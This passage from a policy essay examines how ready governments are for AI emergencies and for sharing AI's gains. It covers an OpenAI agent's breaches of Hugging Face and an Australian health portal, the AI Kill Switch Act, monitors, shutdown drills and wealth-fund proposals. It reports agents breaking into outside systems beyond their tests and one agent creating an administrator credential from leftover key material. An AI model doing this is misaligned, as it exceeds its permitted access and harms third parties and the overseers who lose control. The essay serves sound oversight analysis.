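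Hugging Face detected the intruder itself. On July 16, the company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had told law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By the time they alerted Hugging Face, it had already called the FBI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). The president's technology adviser had been briefed by July 23, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

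A power to order shutdowns would not have shortened those 55 days. Until July 20, no official could have known which company to order to shut down its system, and the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended a week earlier. Agents were still active in OpenAI's own network on July 19, but OpenAI had begun stopping the tests without being ordered to.

The Australian case took longer. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system. *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the government on September 10. The agent had reached public and non-public files, though the government said they held only aggregated statistics. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and the delay "utterly unacceptable" (Xinhua, *OpenAI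 breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). The agency that runs the portal apparently learned of the breach from OpenAI, and the public heard almost two weeks later. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that emails and text messages reveal delays inside the government too.

Both breaches did limited harm, and a government would hear much sooner about an AI system that blacked out a city. But an early shutdown would be most valuable when a model was quietly collecting passwords or copying itself, which would look more like the Medicare intrusion than a blackout.

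Detection can be faster than this. Hugging Face used AI to sort its security alerts, then to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it ran a downloadable model on its own machines. A government emergency team would need a model like that ready in advance, preferably one that the team's own shutdown order would not switch off.

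OpenAI's monitors, which read the reasoning that models write out as they work, were not running on these tests. The company says, with hindsight, that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Its new rules also require staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No government could hear of an incident, consult and issue an order in that time.

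### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no law written specifically for shutting down an AI system in an emergency. The export law behind the June order does not clearly cover a company's internal tests. The Communications Act lets a president close facilities for "wire communication" after proclaiming a war or threat of war, but nobody has tried to apply it to a data centre. A supporter of new legislation told Roll Call that no law even guarantees that companies can shut their models down (*AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

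That proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks.

The bill covers AI systems whose developers used more than $100 million worth of computing power, at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have taken in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. CISA's rules would require such a company to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the model down. The bill sets these deadlines:

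| Action | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| CISA updates the definitions of covered companies and systems, and issues the rules on shutdown capability | 90 days after enactment, then every year |
| CISA publishes voluntary standards for shutting a system down | 180 days after enactment |
| A company reports an incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| A company asks the Secretary to reconsider an order | 48 hours, while the order stays in force |
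| The Secretary answers | 5 days, after which silence counts as a refusal |
| A company goes to a federal appeals court | 60 days after the order |

If there were an incident, the Secretary could give an order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. An incident means that a system resisted a shutdown, hid what it was doing from a monitor, pursued a goal its developer did not intend, or unintentionally caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance, a step many shutdown proposals leave out, and would inspect the site if necessary.

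The power to give orders seems to apply from the day of enactment, without waiting for the rules, though companies would not yet have had to prepare for an order. A bigger limit is that the Secretary must find that an incident "has occurred", so an alarming test result or a credible warning would not be enough. Under this bill, Homeland Security could not have acted on a warning as the Commerce Department did in June.

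The bill allows fines, after a hearing, of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher fine would take about 15% of the revenue of a company that brings in $50 billion a year. If the order shut down products that earned more than $20 million a day, paying the fine would be cheaper than complying, at least until a judge intervened. For that reason, the bill lets the Secretary ask the Attorney General to go to court.

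The 90-day deadline looks optimistic. CISA is also responsible for the delayed rules on reporting cyberattacks, and it lost about a third of its staff in 2025. In late November the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), although Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it became law on the last possible day, January 3, 2027, the rules would be due in early April, 256 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can manage would almost double twice in that time.

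### Why the act might not have covered the breach

The bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began inside a structured test. Officials could argue that the breach still counts because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its agents were still working on the test when they broke in, because they were looking for the answers.

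The exclusion is reasonable because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and might otherwise have to report every time they succeed. Congress could keep the exclusion and add that an incident counts once a system affects anything outside the test environment.

If the revenue test requires the $500 million to come from the system at issue, every new model would also fall outside the law until at least the January after its release, including the months when officials know least about it. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in 2026, so it earned nothing in the previous calendar year. OpenAI's first disclosure of the breach, as later updated (OpenAI, 2026), describes the research model as a prototype that was never intended for release, so it had no sales.

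On a looser reading, OpenAI might qualify through its older products, and the law would then cover any system it had built with enough computing power, whether or not the system was for sale. The sponsors presumably intended something like this, given what had just happened. OpenAI says the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but has not said what it cost to train. On either reading, a well-funded company that sold nothing would be exempt.

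CISA could fix the revenue test on its own, because the bill directs it to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology". The bill doesn't direct it to update the definition of "covered incident", which contains the exclusion for testing, so Congress would probably have to fix that exclusion.

The duty to report might have done more good than the power to give orders. If the law had covered OpenAI and its models, what the internal team saw in late May might have been reportable by mid-June, almost four weeks before the break-in. However, some of the early activity happened while the company was training new models, which may not count as testing. Some states already require incident reports, but such a duty depends on staff recognising what they have seen. The people who handled OpenAI's security incident in early July did not know how significant the earlier signs were.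 On July 31 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee were still asking the company for a briefing, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

### Switching off a model and finding its copies

Even a willing company can take more than a week to switch off a model that only its own staff use. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models. On July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the model at issue and of models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down one more version from the same family, which was little used and which it had only just identified.

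Stopping one model also leaves behind whatever its agents have built. Axios reported that on July 19, during a separate test, another internal OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the system and used it to create a new administrator credential. Besides the model, an effective order would therefore have to cover accounts, passwords and stored code. The bill's list of actions does not mention these or training runs, although the Secretary could order other proportionate steps.

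An official would also need to know which version to stop. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that took part in the breach had reduced safeguards, while the public version had the full set. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100. If the company's own measurement is roughly right, switching off the public version in July would have disrupted many customers for little gain in safety. Under the bill, CISA must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of having users fall back on an earlier model.

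Copies outside the company are much harder to shut down. An order under the bill binds the company that operates the system and sells access to it. If the model copied itself to rented servers, or a thief copied it there, the order would also need to bind the cloud provider, which the bill does not clearly cover. Officials would first have to find the right servers, and no government keeps a record of AI chips that would show them where to look.

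### What a government could not improvise

A government would need many other abilities in an AI crisis, and some of them take a long time to develop. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) set out a way to list them in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. Within each class they chose scenarios that differed as much as possible, instead of the most likely ones, because governments that prepare for one crisis often face another, as Britain did when it planned for pandemic influenza and then faced COVID-19.

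Raters then asked whether each capability would help in each scenario, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored how much difference each capability would make and how much harm it might do.

The August pilot covered 13 of the 65 capabilities on the list. All but one of the 13 generally needed preparation. In loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of them were indispensable, so the absence of any one would defeat the response. If a government had an 80% chance of having each of 12 capabilities ready, and the chances were independent, it would have all of them with a probability of

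$$0.8^{12} \approx 0.07.$$

Mengesha and colleagues call their numbers illustrative, and the numbers are weak evidence. Team members did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings for each capability. The figure of 12 is a maximum, and other scenarios needed fewer. A different team would have written different scenarios, and on many questions the raters had to guess because no government has ever tried what they were rating.

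Even so, the raters were plausibly right that governments could improvise more of what they needed in the cyberattack scenarios than in the loss-of-control scenarios, because governments already have institutions for handling cyberattacks. The share of cases in which a capability would help but nobody could field it in time was 36% for cyberattacks and 62% for loss of control. In July the victim of the hack knew to call the FBI, but no agency had the job of dealing with a model that had escaped its developer.

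Coordination ranked near the top under most of the strategies in the pilot, and it costs little. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead agency for each type of crisis and checking in advance which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators would work. Congress has not chosen these lead agencies. The Kill Switch Act would put Homeland Security in charge, whereas the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary the power to issue its emergency orders.

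Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, had found similar gaps a year before the breach. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) wrote that there was no shared way to analyse such incidents and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Detection depended on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommended that companies write and practise escalation plans, and that governments consider compulsory reporting.

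The Kill Switch Act would set a legal threshold, though it has a gap for testing. Officials can start planning before the Act becomes law. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the federal government, draws on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials routinely prepare for threats without knowing when or in what form they will come.

### Trading halts and the closing of American airspace

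On May 6, 2010, American share indexes that were already falling dropped another 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. During this "flash crash", computers at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the main stock index future for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. Individual shares had no equivalent safeguard across all exchanges, and a few briefly sold for a cent.

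Thirty-five days after the US stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a rule for pausing trading in individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every exchange would pause trading in it for five minutes. The rule applied at first to the companies in the S&P 500 index. The SEC could act this quickly because the exchanges drafted the rules and it already had the legal power to approve them. The exchanges also had live prices and the means to stop trading. A mistaken halt would last only five minutes, so regulators could try the rule and adjust it. The system that later replaced it halted trading almost 1,300 times on August 24, 2015, which made some funds harder to price.

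Closing American airspace on September 11, 2001 relied much more on people. Shortly after 9:40 am, Ben Sliney, on his first day as national operations manager at the Federal Aviation Administration's command centre, ordered all of the about 4,500 aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport. By 12:16 pm no civilian flights remained over the United States, and Canada had agreed to take in more than 200 arriving from abroad.

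Nobody had given such an order before, but controllers diverted and grounded flights every week, and pilots were used to obeying them. The government had also grounded civilian aircraft for up to 12 hours in three exercises between 1960 and 1962, while the military rehearsed for a Soviet attack.

| | Trading halts | Airspace closure | AI in the US, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing authority | SEC approval of exchange rules | Control of civilian air traffic | Export controls, which fit poorly |
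| Live data | Every trade | Radar and radio | Companies' own logs |
| Practised staff | Exchange operators | Thousands of controllers | A few dozen people at CAISI, who test models |
| Trigger | A 10% price move | An official's judgement | No agreed threshold |
| Reach | All exchanges | Nearly every aircraft | Hosted models only |

Neither success prevented the original harm. The trading rule came after the crash, and Sliney gave his order about 75 minutes after controllers in Boston had recognised the first hijacking, when three of the four hijacked planes had already hit their targets. Controllers also had incomplete data because hijackers switched off the transponders on three of the planes, one of which controllers lost track of for more than half an hour. Avoiding detection would help an escaped model for similar reasons, and nothing like radar exists for finding it.

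The trading rules are probably the better model for AI, because software can do damage faster than officials can confer. A company could set its monitors to pause a model automatically when they detect an attack on outside systems, and OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdowns for severe cases. The government could approve the triggers and test whether they work, much as the SEC approves exchange rules. Officials wouldn't need to act as quickly, but they would still need the expertise to judge whether a trigger was any good. Companies might also set the triggers too high if pauses cost them too much money.

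Automatic pauses will miss some cases, so officials and companies also need practice at stopping a model by hand. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants played the National Security Council's senior committee and recommended a response. In a drill closer to those of the 1960s, a company would find and stop every running copy of one model while inspectors timed it. OpenAI needed nine days to do this in July, and no one outside the company checked.

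## Taxing and sharing the gains from AI

Some safety plans also ask governments to support people whose work AI takes over, partly for their welfare and partly for political reasons. Workers have influence because governments need their taxes and employers need their labour. Kokotajlo fears that once AI does nearly all the work, governments will have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) says that people who suddenly lose their incomes may support drastic and destabilising measures, and that automatic payments would make this less likely.

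A monthly payment protects people's living standards but leaves them dependent on whoever controls it. Epoch AI argues that people have more control if they own shares in AI companies, either individually or through a public fund. In the most extreme version of this idea, citizens would own machines fitted with kill switches.

Each of these schemes involves collecting money, holding it unless it is paid out immediately, and distributing it to people. Governments have done some of these tasks much faster than others.

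### The Windfall Clause

A windfall, in this context, means very large profits that AI may bring to a few companies. Under the Windfall Clause, a company would promise to give part of any windfall away, and would do so before it had a serious prospect of earning one. The share rises with the company's profits as a fraction of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The illustrative rates are:

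| Part of profits, as a share of gross world product | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% on the profits from there to $2,680 billion, and 20% on the rest. In billions of dollars, that makes

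$$0.01 \times (2{,}680 - 268) + 0.20 \times (5{,}000 - 2{,}680) = 488.12,$$

or slightly under a tenth of its profits.

The clause requires less from a state than any tax does, but courts would have to enforce it and company law would have to allow it. American directors must act in the company's interest, but courts give them a lot of freedom over donations and judge a decision by what the directors knew at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The company had been valued at $100 million earlier that year, and the options later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax.

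This argument gets weaker as a windfall gets closer. Suppose a company has a probability *p* of owing *P* dollars a year for ever, starting in *n* years, and discounts future money at a rate *r*. The expected cost today is roughly

$$\frac{p\,P}{r\,(1+r)^{n}}.$$

The formula gives a cost of about $1 billion for a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060, at a discount rate of 10%. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate $649 million, about 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. But the cost rises to $188 billion if the chance is 10% and the payments would start in ten years. Few boards could explain that to their shareholders, so the time to sign cheaply was probably several years ago, and no leading developer seems to have done so.

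OpenAI made a related promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the caps with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company. The nonprofit may do well out of this, but it no longer has a claim to everything above the cap, which was the provision meant for a windfall.

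Many people's first reaction to the clause is that governments should tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better, but they argue that persuading a few companies is easier than persuading a political majority, and that a company can send money abroad, whereas governments mostly spend tax revenue at home. They also worry that companies would use accounting tricks to avoid paying.

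### Funds, dividends and accounts

Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in cash. With American companies worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion, the fund would receive $2 trillion a year, or $8,000 for each of 250 million adults. The government would have to value every plot of private land and every large private company each year. The Constitution also requires a "direct" federal tax, such as one on land, to be divided among the states in proportion to their population, so a state with little valuable land would need a much higher rate than its neighbours.

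Plan A has a "citizen's dividend", funded by the fees that companies pay for permits to run AI chips and robots. *Introducing Plan A* puts the dividend at $25,000 per person in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035, while Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* gives $45,000 in 2032 and $1 million by 2035. Some of the difference may come from how each adjusts for falling prices. At $45,000 per person, the first year's payments would cost around $12 trillion, compared with total federal spending of about $7 trillion in 2025. This is affordable in the scenario because the economy is growing by about 85% a year by then. The payments matter a great deal, since only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. But the government can only collect the fees if it knows where the chips and robots are. If companies or foreign governments hid many of them, the dividend would shrink and the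 treaty would offer less protection.

The most radical bill in Congress for sharing the gains from AI is Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), AI companies with annual sales above $200 million would pay a one-time tax of half their stock. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate out their AI business so that the tax applied only to it. A seven-member board, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund and use the fund's shareholder votes to block harmful decisions. Sanders expects the fund to pay about $1,000 per person a year at first.

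That figure looks optimistic. Paying $1,000 to 340 million people takes $340 billion a year. The bill lets Congress spend 5% of the fund's value annually, so the fund would have to hold about $6.8 trillion in shares to cover these payments alone, without the housing, education and health care it is also meant to support. The fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders says the money would come from company dividends. Large American companies pay dividends of little more than 1% of their market value, and many AI companies make no profit from which to pay them. The fund could therefore hold very valuable shares and still have almost nothing to distribute for years.

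President Trump prefers voluntary stakes. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, or a one-time sum of about $175 per American. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post about a Financial Times report, describes Altman's suggestion that OpenAI and its rivals each give 5% to a public fund. Altman says he wants Americans to share in AI's gains, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises other possible motives, such as winning Trump's favour or securing government contracts. As of July, the White House had not published any details.

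A public stake could also make the other safety plans harder to carry out. Axios points out that it would give the government a financial reason to help these companies grow. If the government had owned half of Anthropic in June 2026, ordering the company to withdraw its best models would have cost the public fund money. Sanders intends the stake to make such plans easier to carry out by giving his board votes, but the board would also be under pressure to keep the annual payments coming.

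The companies' own proposals are less definite. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". They include a public wealth fund, a shift of taxes from wages to profits and capital gains, and a levy on automated labour, according to Fortune (2026). In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework with responses for three levels of disruption: unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and above any historical peak. Responses to the first level include investment accounts for everyone, which donors or the government could fund partly with AI companies' shares. The response to the second relies on longer unemployment benefits and might also include rules to make companies replace workers more slowly. For the third, Anthropic lists a possible basic income and possible taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use, but says it is "not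 yet ready to advocate specific policies".

Other politicians have made similar proposals. A roadmap from Senator Kelly's office would have AI companies pay into a fund for workers and infrastructure. Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for the House, announced an "AI dividend" in April 2026, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026).

| Design | To collect | To hold | To pay |
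|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Courts that enforce the promise | A distributor that companies and the public trust | Ways to reach people in many countries |
| Altman's equity fund | Yearly valuations of land and large companies | A fund that can own shares in most big companies | A list of all adults |
| Plan A dividend | A register of chips and robots | Little, since fees go straight out | A list of all adults, and partners abroad |
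| Sanders's bill | Rules to split companies up and keep them from moving abroad | A board that votes half the shares | Dividends from companies that may pay none |
| Anthropic's accounts | Public money or donated shares | An account for each person | Rules on when people can withdraw |

### Collecting: the international minimum tax

Multinational companies can lower their tax bills by booking profits in countries with low rates. An AI company could do this easily, because its main assets are software and model weights, which it can license from anywhere. In July 2013 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a plan to stop the practice.

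It took until October 2021 for 136 countries to agree on a minimum tax of 15% for companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a company pays only 9% in one country, that country can charge the missing six points. If it doesn't, the company's home country can, and failing that, other countries where the company operates can. This makes it pointless for a tax haven to keep its rate below 15%, since another government would collect the difference. The first countries applied the rules in January 2024, more than ten years after the OECD's plan, and companies' first returns were due in June 2026.

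The United States helped negotiate the deal, but Congress never passed a law to join it. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump declared that it had no force in the United States. Republicans in Congress then proposed a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. They dropped it after the other G7 governments agreed that June to make an exception. In January 2026 the wider group of countries, by then 147, adopted that exception, which frees groups with American headquarters from the two back-up charges. Other countries can still charge the minimum on profits earned within their borders, and the United States keeps its own, somewhat lower, minimum tax on foreign profits. The exception covers most of the companies likely to earn an AI windfall, because they are American.

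A companion agreement came closer to the goal of the Windfall Clause. It would have let countries tax part of the largest companies' profits according to where their customers live, even if the companies had no office there. Governments missed a June 2024 deadline to sign it.

The minimum tax is a harsh comparison because it needed the consent of well over 100 governments. A single country can be much quicker. Britain announced a windfall tax on oil and gas producers on May 26, 2022, and Parliament passed it seven weeks later. The tax took an extra 25% of profits that the tax authority already calculated separately, so officials had little new to set up. In the United States, Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act in August 1935, and employers began paying its large new payroll tax in January 1937, less than 17 months later.

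If AI companies made large taxable profits, an AI tax could follow the British example, and Congress would only have to raise the corporate tax rate. But it would be hard to raise enough money. In fiscal 2025, payroll taxes brought in about a third of federal revenue and the corporate tax less than a tenth. If wages disappeared, the corporate tax would have to raise nearly five times as much as it does now just to replace payroll taxes, before paying anyone a dividend. A tax on AI developers would also miss the gains that go to companies that use AI, to chip makers, or to customers through lower prices.

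This is why many proposals would tax something new. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) assess taxes on robots, compute and tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. *Token Taxes*, by Irwin, Wu and Barez, favours a surcharge each time someone buys the use of a model. The surcharge would raise money where people use AI, wherever the servers are, and the paper argues that governments could enforce it through existing means of governing compute. Those means are weaker than the paper suggests. The US export bureau cannot say where tens of thousands of chips are, and a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines makes no purchase to tax. A token tax could probably raise money from the big commercial services, which make most of the sales, but a high rate would push customers towards downloaded models.

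Sanders's tax on stock doesn't depend on profits, but it raises a constitutional question. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge it in court. In 2024 the Supreme Court left open whether Congress can tax people's holdings, as opposed to their income, without dividing the tax among the states by population. A lawsuit could delay the fund for years, and the government might lose.

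### Holding: Alaska's oil fund

In 1968, oil companies announced a huge discovery at Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's northern coast. The state owned the land, so it could collect royalties without creating a new tax. In 1969 it sold drilling rights for $900 million, several times its annual budget, and spent the money within a few years. Many Alaskans thought the state had wasted it, which built support for a fund that politicians could not easily spend.

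Alaska's constitution barred lawmakers from reserving revenue for a particular purpose, so creating the fund required an amendment. Voters approved it by about two to one in November 1976. It puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund, and lawmakers can spend only the earnings. Oil began to flow through the pipeline the following June, so the fund was ready before most of the money arrived. The Windfall Clause's supporters want arrangements for sharing AI profits to be ready early too. But Alaska had more than eight years between the discovery of the oil and the amendment, because the oil was worth little until an 800-mile pipeline was built. AI may allow less time, because a company can start selling a new model on the day it finishes testing.

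The dividend came later still, 14 years after the discovery. A 1980 law would have paid residents according to how long they had lived in Alaska, but two recent arrivals sued, and the US Supreme Court struck the law down in June 1982. The state had a replacement ready and sent every eligible resident $1,000 that month.

The fund has grown to more than $80 billion, but the dividend has been less secure. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money. The state's supreme court upheld the veto a year later, and politicians have argued over the amount nearly every year since. Alaskans received $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 each in 2025. Nobody has managed to abolish the dividend, presumably because almost every voter gets it. But people who had lost their jobs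 to AI would find it hard to live on an income that could fall by more than two-thirds in three years.

The federal government can already acquire shares quickly. The American Action Forum, a think tank, counts more than a dozen companies in which the Trump administration has taken direct stakes. The administration didn't have to wait for Congress because it used existing powers over defence production and chip subsidies or converted government loans. But no constitutional rule protects the shares, and a later president could sell them or use them to reward allies. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund. Giving that fund the constitutional protection Alaska's has would require an amendment to the US Constitution, which three-quarters of the states must approve.

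### Paying: the pandemic programmes

| Programme | Law signed | First payments | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payments of up to $1,200 per adult | March 27, 2020 | About 2 weeks later | Two more rounds, each under a new law |
| New unemployment benefits for the self-employed | March 27, 2020 | 38 days later, in the average state | Ended in September 2021 |
| Monthly child payments | March 11, 2021 | July 15, 126 days later | Ended after six payments |

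The payments in the first line of the table were among the fastest the US government has ever made to so many people. The CARES Act, the main pandemic relief law of spring 2020, required the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to send money to most households. By early June, the IRS had made about 159 million payments worth $267 billion. Similar payments in 2008 had taken two and a half months to begin. The IRS got faster with practice, and the first transfers of a second round that December went out two days after the president signed the law.

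The IRS could do this because most adults had recently filed a tax return, often with a bank account number on it. It did badly where its records were poor. It sent almost $1.4 billion to people who had died, and by September about nine million people who might qualify had still received nothing, mostly because they earned too little to file a return. These errors were small relative to the total, but the people left out were among the poorest.

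Unemployment benefits were much harder to deliver. Each state runs its own system, and some used software from the 1970s. Lawmakers had wanted to replace a fixed share of each worker's lost wages but settled on an extra $600 a week for every recipient, because many states' computers could not do the calculation quickly. Most recipients therefore got more than they had earned at work. Self-employed people normally can't claim these benefits, so states had to build a new programme for them. The Labor Department's inspector general found that the average state took 38 days to make its first payment. Many claimants waited far longer.

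Fraud was also far worse. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2023 that criminals had taken $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. At first, states had to accept applicants' word about their earnings, and many had no good way to check identities. Congress set aside $2 billion in 2021 to repair the systems, then took half of it back in 2023.

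Anthropic's framework relies on unemployment insurance at its second level of disruption, but acknowledges that the delivery systems are not ready for a large shock. It suggests extending benefits automatically when unemployment rises, so that Congress would not have to vote each time. An automatic trigger is a good idea, but it won't help if the computer systems that pay the benefits fail.

The IRS, which had never paid families monthly before, took four months to build the system for the child payments. At METR's rate, the length of task AI can manage doubles in slightly more time than that. From July 2021 the IRS sent up to $300 a month per child to the families of about 60 million children. Congress had authorised the larger benefit for only one year to hold down the official cost, and supporters expected to renew it. In December the extension failed in the Senate for lack of one Democratic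 vote. By the Census Bureau's broader measure, child poverty rose from 5.2% in 2021 to 12.4% in 2022, partly because other pandemic aid had also ended.

So a government with good records can send money to almost everyone within weeks, even if it has never done so before, but paying people according to their circumstances is much harder. The government borrowed the money for all three programmes, so none of them needed a new tax. Borrowing works for a temporary shock, but a permanent income would soon become too expensive to fund that way. Paying every American adult $1,200 a month would cost almost $4 trillion a year, over half of what the federal government now spends. Raising that much would require a large new tax. Keeping the payments going would require either repeated votes or the kind of protection that even Alaska gives only to its fund's capital, not to the dividends.

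There would be no equivalent of the IRS to handle payments abroad. Benzinga reports that in Plan A the United States also sends an average of $1,200 a year to each of about four billion adults in other countries. That is $4.8 trillion a year, roughly 70 times what the United States spent on foreign aid in 2023. According to Anthropic, only 52% of the world's people have any social protection, so in many countries officials would have to build a payment system first.

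Existing systems can also lose capacity. The IRS lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025, so it might not perform as well as it did in 2020 if Congress gave it the same task again.

### If jobs disappear slowly

All this matters less if AI replaces workers gradually. When *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reported on the company's plans in June, the latest US unemployment rate was 4.3%, below the first of Anthropic's three levels. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence of widespread job losses from AI as of July. Anthropic cites studies finding weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations, but that is far from mass unemployment. If job losses were spread over twenty years, Congress would have time to design and test a tax and repair the unemployment systems. Social Security paid its first monthly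 benefit less than five years after the law passed.

A slow decline could also be hard to see in the unemployment rate, because people may keep their jobs while their pay falls, or stop looking for work and drop out of the count. Anthropic therefore wants governments to also watch wages and labour's share of national income. The United States taxes wages more heavily than capital, so tax revenue would start to fall early in the decline, as income shifted from workers to owners and more people needed help.

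Funds need the extra time most because their investments take years to grow. Anthropic would therefore open its investment accounts before any disruption is visible. Even then, $1,000 invested at a 7% return a year is worth less than $2,000 after ten years, which is under two weeks' pay for a typical full-time American worker. The accounts would need far larger deposits to replace much lost pay, and the company accepts that they alone could not make up for a permanent job loss that came soon.

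A sudden loss of jobs might in some ways be easier for a government to handle, at least at first. American unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.8% in April, and Congress had approved the direct payments before the worst figures came out. If jobs disappear slowly, nobody has to act in a particular year, and the companies that would pay are already better organised than the workers who would benefit. Sanders complains that AI companies can spend heavily against their opponents in elections. When Bores announced his dividend, super PACs backed by the industry were increasing their spending against him, and most of the people his plan is meant to protect still had their jobs.

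## Plans that ask less of government

Laws and agencies take a long time to create, so some AI safety plans rely on fewer of them. Companies would publish their own safety rules, pay outsiders to check them, or voluntarily hold back a dangerous model. Other plans would have governments prepare now and leave most regulation for later. These plans can start sooner than a treaty or a licensing law, and several already have. They still depend on government, but usually later, when an official must act on a company's report or a judge must decide what a company owes.

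### California and New York

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have been the first American AI safety law. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom and called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical".

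When Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He soon turned out to be partly right. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1, which was released in January 2025. That made the bill's cost threshold more or less obsolete within months, and California would have needed another bill to change it. But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, has much the same weakness. It covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, and its strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

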